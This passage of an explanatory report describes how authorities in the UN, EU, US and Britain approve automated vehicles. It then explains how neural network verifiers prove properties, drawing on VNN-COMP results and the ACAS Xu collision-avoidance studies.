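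The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, which the global regulation leaves "at the option of the Contracting Party". An assessor uses the system description and the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios, and may run them in simulation. Some scenarios can be at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. For example, an assessor could test whether the taxi stops safely in thicker fog than the applicant has declared. A few dozen such tests can show that a claim is false, but they cannot establish how rarely the taxi fails.

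After approval, the applicant monitors its fleet and reports to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), a US nonprofit, describes prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones and periodic reports on trends. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety data. The European Commission has studied whether near misses and risky maneuvers could give earlier warning than crashes. It tested several measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The best measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The recordings came from human drivers, so the result may not apply to software that keeps its distance well but misreads a traffic signal.

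| Stage | What the applicant supplies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Policies, training plans, records | Audits the company |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence, with an independent review | Reviews the argument and may ask for more |
| Testing | Results from simulation, track and road | Assesses the test environments; may run confirmatory tests |
| Service | Reports of occurrences and trends, recorded data | Reviews the reports and investigates |

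### What the rules require of a trained model

The published outlines of the two instruments and their guidance mention no separate requirements for machine-learning components, no requirement for formal proof and no minimum robustness score. The drafters intended the global regulation to be "performance based and technology neutral", so the pedestrian detector must meet the same requirements as hand-written code. They did discuss the subject, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a "clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence" among the working papers.

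Japan has since asked whether neutral rules are enough. In October 2026 it proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions, to reproduce its behavior and to find the cause of an accident. The last difficulty conflicts with the existing process, which requires an applicant whose taxi crashes in testing to explain why. Japan suggests identifying the problems first, then considering requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amending the rules.

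According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles and plans to submit it in June 2027. A draft outline of its risk management section, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, covers traceability, treating data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact" and the need to draw confidence from several sources of evidence. These topics overlap with EASA's learning assurance, but EASA has already turned them into detailed objectives.

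Results from verification tools therefore reach the authority through the safety case. Failure searches fit most clearly there, since the rules already require simulation and the authority assesses the simulator. An applicant may also include a proof that small changes in brightness do not make the detector miss a pedestrian in any of 10,000 test images, or a score for the detector's accuracy in simulated rain. The authority then has to decide for itself how well these results support the claim that the taxi detects pedestrians well enough.

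European applicants have worked with a similar system for longer. The EU adopted its own approval rules for automated vehicles in 2022. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these rules also cover safety management, traffic scenarios, the validation of virtual tools and in-service reporting. As with aircraft, the EU AI Act will affect cars indirectly, through future vehicle rules.

The UN's guidance document is the most likely place to find more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a spring draft that the drafters expected to restructure and refine by September. The latest version, dated November 13, 2026, went to the World Forum's November session. The document explains the regulation's requirements, but any new ones would have to come through amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting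 group foresees at least two rounds of amendments.

### What the ISO standards cover

Car makers already follow voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a safety case often includes the evidence they prepare for these standards. Three of them apply to the pedestrian detector, and each covers a different cause of danger.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by electrical or electronic malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake that makes the software discard an image. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily people can avoid harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D, unlike in aviation, is the most demanding. At level D, the standard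 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. It sets no such target for mistakes by a trained model whose hardware and code are working correctly.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. Low sun may blind a working camera, or a detector may mistake a person on a poster for a pedestrian. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger climbing into the driver's seat. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones through analysis and testing. Stress testing in simulation helps with discovery because it searches for failures that nobody has listed.

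ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts the other two standards to AI components and adds a development cycle that covers requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring in service. If the detector misses wheelchair users because few of them appear in its training images, the engineers would use ISO/PAS 8800 to trace the weakness to the data and correct it. The document describes the kinds of evidence a developer should gather, but it does not set a pass mark for a detector.

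The UN rules do not require compliance with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants authorities to accept compliance with them as meeting the matching parts of the safety management rules, so that manufacturers do not have to document the same work twice. That may be reasonable for procedures, but it would help less in assessing the detector's performance, which an authority can judge only from results.

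### The United States: oversight after sale

In the United States, an automated vehicle that meets federal safety standards can go on sale without federal approval of how it drives. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and windshield wipers, and include no test of whether software can recognize a pedestrian. States set their own conditions for operation on public roads.

NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance. A maker that wants to leave out a steering wheel or another required part needs an exemption, and one legal ground for granting it is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new procedure that pairs an exemption with an operational authorization limiting how the vehicles may be used. A service might begin at low speed in one district, and NHTSA could widen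 the terms as the system improves. The agency could then demand evidence at each step, but only from makers that need an exemption.

For other vehicles, NHTSA relies mainly on evidence from crashes. A standing order issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and NHTSA calls these crashes a primary source of information about possible defects. In June 2025 the agency narrowed the order to drop reports that had seldom led to action. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

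The two crash counts do not show which technology is safer, because they don't include how many miles each technology drove. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to collect that mileage. It also wants reports to state whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved. An investigator could use these details to check the safety case against what happened, for example if a taxi that should stop in heavy rain had kept driving.

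The United States voted for the global regulation, but adopting it would be difficult because federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a maker can run the test and know whether its vehicle passes. A safety case needs a reviewer's judgment, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to approve safety cases before vehicles are sold. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations.

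NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026 that it is writing its own performance requirements. AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA plans new autonomous vehicle safety requirements by 2028* reports that the agency will seek comment on which driving skills to require and how to test them objectively. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly adding chapters on safety cases and advanced verification methods, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

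### Britain: authorization before use

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorize a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers judge safety against a published statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard closely resembles the benchmark in the UN rules, which Britain helped to write.

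The Act also makes a named company, the authorized self-driving entity, answerable for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. An operator needs a license to run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Once vehicles are in use, the government can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorization. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn their causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant facts, which gives an authority some protection when nearly all the evidence comes from the applicant.

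British regulators could in principle catch a defective detector at the authorization stage, whereas NHTSA in the United States might learn of it only from crash reports. In practice the difference is still small, because most of the British system is not yet operating. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

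### Safety cases or pass/fail tests

Fixed tests are possible for narrow tasks. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, comes with guidance that describes a model driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h the car covers about 19 meters in that time. The automated system is expected to avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided, and any authority can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

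A city taxi meets far more situations than published tests could describe. Its developers could also train the model on those tests, so a pass would be weak evidence of how it handles other streets. A safety case can use evidence suited to the vehicle. A highway truck needs evidence that it can detect objects far ahead, and a taxi needs evidence that it can cope with cyclists and parked cars. The maker can also revise the argument after each software update. The University of Warwick's *Global rules for automated vehicles announced* calls the safety case a key feature of the new rules and a departure from traditional vehicle regulation, though the university's researchers helped draft the rules and so are not neutral. AAMVA (2026), the association of US state vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

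The proposed guidance lets makers choose how to define the competent and careful driver, without presuming that any approach is better than another, so authorities lack a common measure. Suppose that all drivers average two serious crashes per million miles, and that sober, attentive drivers average one. An automated taxi that averages 1.5 would meet the first benchmark but fail the second. Under mutual recognition, one authority's choice also affects the others. Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities applied to countries that receive an approval, and Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the country granting it.

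Consumer groups and manufacturers both complain about the missing measure but want different remedies. Consumer Reports asks for objective criteria and independent assessment. It fears that safety cases would otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly argued that, under the EU's rules, regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants measurable criteria, but it opposes review before sale and says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed. It warns that manufacturers could face endless testing because the draft doesn't define how many scenarios are enough.

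In the proposed guidance on testing how a system hands over or stops when it cannot continue, the European Commission suggested that makers explain their choice and number of scenarios, and it removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. An authority can still ask for a statistical justification, but an applicant that explains its choice without statistics has not clearly broken a rule.

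An authority could combine the two approaches. It could require every city taxi to pass the same few hundred pedestrian tests, keep some of them secret so that developers cannot train on them, and use the safety case for everything the tests don't cover. US law makes keeping tests secret difficult, because a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicle has to know the tests in advance.

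## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set, which may be small. A valid proof covers even the inputs in that set that nobody has tried, whereas testing a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images shows only how it behaves on those images.

### The problem

The user supplies a network f with frozen weights, a set X of inputs and a property P of the outputs. The verifier must either prove that P(f(x)) is true for every x in X or find a counterexample, which is an input x in X that makes P(f(x)) false.

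For an ACAS Xu network, the input set X is usually a box, with a range for each of the five inputs. To describe an intruder close and straight ahead, an engineer sets narrow ranges for distance and bearing, and the output condition P requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. Image networks more often need a proof of local robustness, which means that the output stays acceptable for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen input. X then contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a chosen photograph by at most a small amount ε, and P requires that the correct label still has the highest score. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of that range, such as 1/255 for one step of brightness.

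According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), more than a dozen verifiers exist, and most share a language, VNN-LIB, for writing properties. In VNN-LIB, the user describes a counterexample to the property, not the property itself. The verifier reports "sat" (satisfiable) if an input fits the description and "unsat" if none does, so an applicant hopes for "unsat".

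A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that incomplete methods are typically still sound. They sometimes return "unknown", but when they report a proof, the property holds. Even if a method is sound in theory, programming mistakes or rounding errors can make a tool that implements it give a wrong verdict.

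### Why exact verification is hard

Fixing the pattern of on and off ReLU neurons reduces the network to weighted sums. If linear inequalities describe X and P, as they normally do, linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly decide whether any input that produces that pattern breaks the property. However, an ACAS Xu network can have as many as 2³⁰⁰ patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

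Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right hint. Here the hint is a counterexample's on-off pattern. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every question in NP.

Researchers show that verification is this hard by translating a known NP-complete problem into a network. They usually use 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way.

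One version of the translation writes false as 0 and true as 1, and gives each clause a neuron. For the clause above, the neuron is ReLU(c − a − b). It equals 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination. The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so each variable x needs two more neurons to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. A formula with v variables and m clauses becomes a network with v inputs and m + 2v hidden neurons. A verifier that finds an input making all these quantities zero, or proves that there is none, has determined whether the formula can be satisfied.

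Computer scientists know of no method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most think that none exists. But NP-completeness describes the worst case. In many real problems, most neurons are stable, meaning that they are either on for every input in X or off for every input in X. The verifier has to consider both cases only for the remaining neurons.

### Bounding the output

A small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, shows how the methods work. It computes z = x₁ − x₂ and returns y = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). At least one of the two neurons is always zero, so y equals |x₁ − x₂| and cannot exceed 1, a bound that a verifier has to calculate.

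The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. Since z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−z). Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, which would require z to be both 1 and −1.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on z. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

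ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and, in the same way, ReLU(−z) ≤ (−z + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds these bounds, z cancels, leaving the exact bound y ≤ 1. In general, if a neuron's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). In a larger network, the verifier substitutes such lines one layer at a time until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

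Now suppose the property is that y − 0.5z is at least −0.1. The property is true, because the lowest value is 0, but proving it requires lower bounds on the neurons. The obvious choice is 0 for each. Then y is at least 0 and −0.5z is at least −0.5, so the total is at least −0.5. This bound is below −0.1, so the result is inconclusive. It isn't a counterexample, because no input produces −0.5. When z = 1, the value that makes −0.5z lowest, y is 1 and the total is 0.5.

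A better lower bound can make the proof succeed. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). With slope 0.5 for ReLU(z) and slope 0 for ReLU(−z), the total is at least 0.5z − 0.5z = 0, which proves the property. α,β-CROWN, a verifier led from the University of Illinois, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, making repeated small adjustments like those used to train a network. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer, and sometimes no choice of slopes is enough to prove the property.

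### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound divides an inconclusive problem into smaller ones, bounds each of them, and divides again wherever the answer is still unclear. In the example, the best division is by the sign of z:

- If z ≥ 0, then y = z, so y − 0.5z = 0.5z, which is at least 0.
- If z ≤ 0, then y = −z, so y − 0.5z = −1.5z, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. The verifier no longer needs approximate lines, because within each case both neurons are stable.

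A verifier can also divide the inputs. If it cuts the square of possible inputs into quarters, z can still change sign in two of them, and there the zero lower bounds give −0.25. Quartering those two gives −0.125, which is still not enough, and a third round gives −0.0625. The proof now consists of 22 boxes instead of two cases. Dividing inputs still works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but an image has thousands of pixels to divide. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the French verifier PyRAT divides inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

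Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks if the verifier solves these cases exactly, but the number of cases can double with each neuron it splits. The argument does not extend to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because a shorter piece of the curve is still curved.

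Most verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts from a random input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the property. Whenever the input leaves X, the method returns it to the edge of X. If the property had required y − 0.5z to be at least 0.1, this search would soon reach inputs where x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal and y − 0.5z is close to 0. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it.

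### Handing the problem to a solver

Verifiers can also translate the network into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. The solver receives the network's equations and the opposite of the property, here y − 0.5z < −0.1. For each neuron, either z ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) = z, or z ≤ 0 and ReLU(z) = 0. The solver tries combinations of these cases and checks whether all the equations and inequalities can be true together. Here they conflict for both signs of z, so there is no counterexample.

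Trying every combination would take far too long for a real network. Modern solvers therefore record why a combination failed and skip others that would fail for the same reason, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. The verifier NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines this technique with approximate bounds that rule out many combinations using little computation.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable d that must be either 0 or 1. If p stands for ReLU(z), and z lies between −1 and 1, four inequalities are enough:

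p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ d, p ≤ z + 1 − d.

Setting d = 1 forces p to equal z, and setting d = 0 forces p to equal 0. An optimization program then searches for the lowest value of y − 0.5z and finds 0. Such programs usually start by letting d be a fraction. Adding the last two inequalities then gives p ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same line that bound propagation uses, and the program then branches on d. The methods therefore overlap, and tools often combine them. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds by propagation and then passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

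### Computing the set of possible outputs

Reachability analysis follows the whole set X through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether every output in the resulting set satisfies P. The tool needs a way to describe sets that is easy to calculate with, such as the zonotope, which has a center and a list of error terms that different quantities can share. A zonotope method might describe ReLU(z) as z/2 + 1/4 and ReLU(−z) as −z/2 + 1/4, each with a separate error of up to 1/4 in either direction. Their sum is 1/2 with an error of up to 1/2, which gives the exact range for y, 0 to 1. For y − 0.5z, however, the same description gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the tool has to split the problem.

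Star sets can give an exact answer. Whenever a neuron's input can change sign, the tool splits the set in two and tracks both pieces, which again can double the work at each such neuron. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can use exact sets to construct all the inputs that break a property. Engineers could then see whether the failures occupy a small part of X or most of it, which they cannot learn from a single counterexample.

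| Method | Lower bound it finds for y − 0.5z | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation alone | −0.5 with zero lower bounds, 0 with tuned slopes | No |
| Branch and bound | 0 after one split on the sign of z | Yes |
| SMT | None needed; it shows that no input falls below −0.1 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0 | Yes |
| Approximate reachable sets | −0.5 | No |
| Exact reachable sets | 0 | Yes |

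A complete verifier is guaranteed to prove or disprove a property only if its running time is unlimited. With a two-minute limit, it may, like an incomplete one, stop without an answer, leaving the applicant with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu properties

Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, in 2017. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the ACAS Xu networks, which became the solver's best-known test. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming that adjusts a trial solution until it satisfies every inequality. It also repairs values that violate a ReLU constraint, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

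The researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network could break that limit without changing its instruction to the pilot, so a violation does not always mean danger.

The same group later applied four of the properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, for a total of 186 checks. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some checks never finished. The group behind Reluplex has since replaced it with a newer solver, Marabou.

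Entrants in the annual verification competition now have 116 seconds for each check. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45, excluding startup time. The counterexamples show that even the most studied networks in this field do not satisfy every property their developers required.

### What the competition measures

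The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a group of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours. The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal price. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and earns nothing if it runs out of time.

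α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Entrants vote on which benchmarks belong to the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Instances in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by the winner | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Settled by the winner, leaving out safeNLP | 1,495 of 1,619 (92%) | 2,084 of 2,293 (91%) |

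The last row excludes a benchmark of sentence classifiers that makes up about a third of all instances. The networks in this benchmark have only 128 hidden neurons, and the winner solved all of its instances in both years.

These percentages do not measure how safe the networks are, because a counterexample counts as a success for the tool. The winner's 3,164 results in 2026 were 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The percentages also depend on the choice of instances. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 image classifier benchmark removed the images that simple bound propagation could handle, so the score understates what the tools can do with ordinary images. On the other hand, developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them.

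In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen entered a basic tool, SuperSimple, to show how much the advanced techniques add. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without splitting. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%, and gave 14 wrong answers. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so for these networks splitting helps mainly with proofs.

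Vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than the winner, whose developers have built on years of published research. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, but regulators will still want to know how the code was checked.

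König ran eight complete verifiers, some from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, on 79 networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The verifiers used their default settings, as an applicant's engineers might. For the digit networks with ReLUs, at least one of the three verifiers that use graphics processors settled 2,308 of 2,500 instances, but only 948 were settled by all three. An applicant who gets no answer from one tool may therefore get one from another. Some network designs were too hard for nearly all the verifiers. When the digit networks also contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighboring values, the three verifiers together settled 128 of 400 instances.

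### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The 2026 results for the winner show that a larger network is not always harder to verify.

| Benchmark | Task | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Choosing a turn instruction | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
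| ViT | Classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Recognizing German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying larger images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The winning tool settled every VGGNet16 instance, even though that network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the ViT networks. Some of the VGGNet16 instances change only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The ViT networks are vision transformers, and their attention mechanism uses several kinds of curved function that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The people who proposed the ViT benchmark had also removed its easy instances. Another tool, ACT, reported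 proofs for all 200 ViT instances, but it gave wrong verdicts on other benchmarks.

The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of stability by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes it harder to verify. An authority therefore can't judge from a network's size alone whether a proof is feasible. The property, the size of X and how the developers built and trained the network also matter.

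For aviation, the Collins RUL result is the most encouraging. Collins Aerospace proposed the benchmark as a realistic future use of neural networks in avionics. The networks read a series of sensor readings and estimate a component's remaining useful life (RUL). The properties limit how far the estimate may move when some readings change by between 5% and 40%, require it to move in the right direction when certain readings rise or fall, and require it to stay within a given range under stated conditions. Engineers can write all of these as ordinary requirements. Seven tools settled every instance in 2026.

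The new version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, can also express properties that involve two networks, such as EASA's comparison of a model before and after conversion.

### Comparison with the perception models in vehicles

A two-megapixel color camera, which would be ordinary on a new car, produces six million numbers per image. The object detector in VNN-COMP, a reduced version of YOLOv2, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. Its proposers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network to make verification simpler. The property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the pixels. In 2026, the winner proved the property for 66 of 72 instances and did not settle the other six.

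Car makers publish little about the size of their networks. Daggitt (2026), a developer of the new VNN-LIB, said in a talk that even small neural networks have tens of millions of parameters. Most of the image networks in the competition have fewer than four million. VGGNet16 is an exception, but its 18 instances provide little evidence about networks of its size.

The benchmark closest to a real camera in input size comes from Collins Aerospace and has 1.2 million inputs. All six of its instances have counterexamples, and four tools found every one. This shows that verifiers can find failures on large images, but doesn't show that they can prove there are none. Similarly, on the road-sign networks, the winner's 36 results were all counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance.

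Successful proofs for image networks often cover very small changes. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognizes an indoor object when the camera moves. The winning tool settled 99 of 100 instances, but the movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimeter and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which are far smaller than the movements of a car's camera on a rough road.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained this way to classify the small photographs in a collection called CIFAR-10. Those trained to withstand changes of eight brightness steps per pixel classify about 57% of the original photographs correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. No authority would accept a pedestrian detector that was wrong four times in ten just because it was easier to verify. Even with this training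 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across the benchmark's six networks.

Placing an image generator in front of the network also makes the problem smaller. Researchers did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces the view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. The property now concerns positions and headings, which an engineer can specify, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

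## From a proof about a network to a claim about the whole system

A proof about a neural network covers a single calculation, but an aircraft or car repeats that calculation many times. An ACAS Xu network chooses an instruction, the aircraft begins to turn, and a second later, when both aircraft have moved, the system runs a network again on new inputs. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a closed loop. To rule out a collision, an applicant must also reason about how the aircraft moves, what its sensors report and what the other traffic does.

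One of the ACAS Xu properties requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still turn the aircraft too late, or reverse the turn a few seconds later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) observes that most research on these networks has examined such single-step properties, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions.

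### Following a set of states around the loop

Closed-loop reachability calculates every situation a system could get into from a given set of starting situations. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the state might be its distance from the centerline and its heading. The tool repeats four steps:

1. Take the set of states the aircraft could be in now.
2. Work out which inputs the sensors could send to the network in those states.
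3. Use a neural network verifier to bound the network's possible outputs.
4. Apply the equations of motion to get the set of states the aircraft could be in next.

If none of these sets includes a state off the runway, the aircraft cannot leave the runway during the period analyzed. The true sets usually have complicated shapes, so the tool encloses each one in a larger, simpler shape, called an over-approximation. The method remains sound because the larger shape contains every state the aircraft could reach. But if that shape extends past the runway edge, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may never go there.

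Over-approximation can grow quickly. Suppose an aircraft is within 1 meter of the centerline, and its controller halves the offset at each step. The true range shrinks from ±1 meter to ±0.5 and then ±0.25. A crude tool calculates that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5 meters and adds it to the position as if the two were unrelated. The result includes the case where an aircraft 1 meter to the left moves another half meter left, which this controller would never cause. The calculated range grows to ±1.5 meters, then ±2.25, and after ten steps it is ±58 meters, when the true range is about ±1 millimeter.

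Better tools track how the correction depends on the position. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces. For an aircraft between 0.9 and 1 meter to the right, even the crude method gives a next position between 0.4 and 0.55 meters, close to the true range of 0.45 to 0.5. However, splitting each variable into 20 pieces produces 400 combinations for two variables and about four quadrillion for the twelve that describe a small drone. Other remedies are to analyze several time steps together or to work backward from the unsafe states.

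### Unsafe encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran set out to prove, by working backward, that the 45 early ACAS Xu networks prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after losing their vertical separation. They made assumptions that favored the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

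One study avoided the difficulty of bounding the networks by changing the system slightly. Before each calculation, the modified system rounded the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, at first in steps of 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second. The networks then received only a finite number of inputs, so a computer could run them on each one.

The researchers divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if it had followed a particular instruction. It ran the networks on the rounded states there and kept those in which a network would have given that instruction. The program repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If no earlier states remained, the piece was unreachable. If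 the aircraft were that far apart, the program had found a path from a normal starting point to a collision. The researchers then replayed that path without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

The search found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the aircraft back into danger. In a third, the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the aircraft a few seconds before the collision, so its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the instruction changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the bearing's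 value a strong candidate for the root cause of this collision.

Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. An applicant could build the rounding into the product so that the proof applied to the system that flies. They suggest this could be attractive for certification, because the method works for a network of any size and usually reduces performance only slightly.

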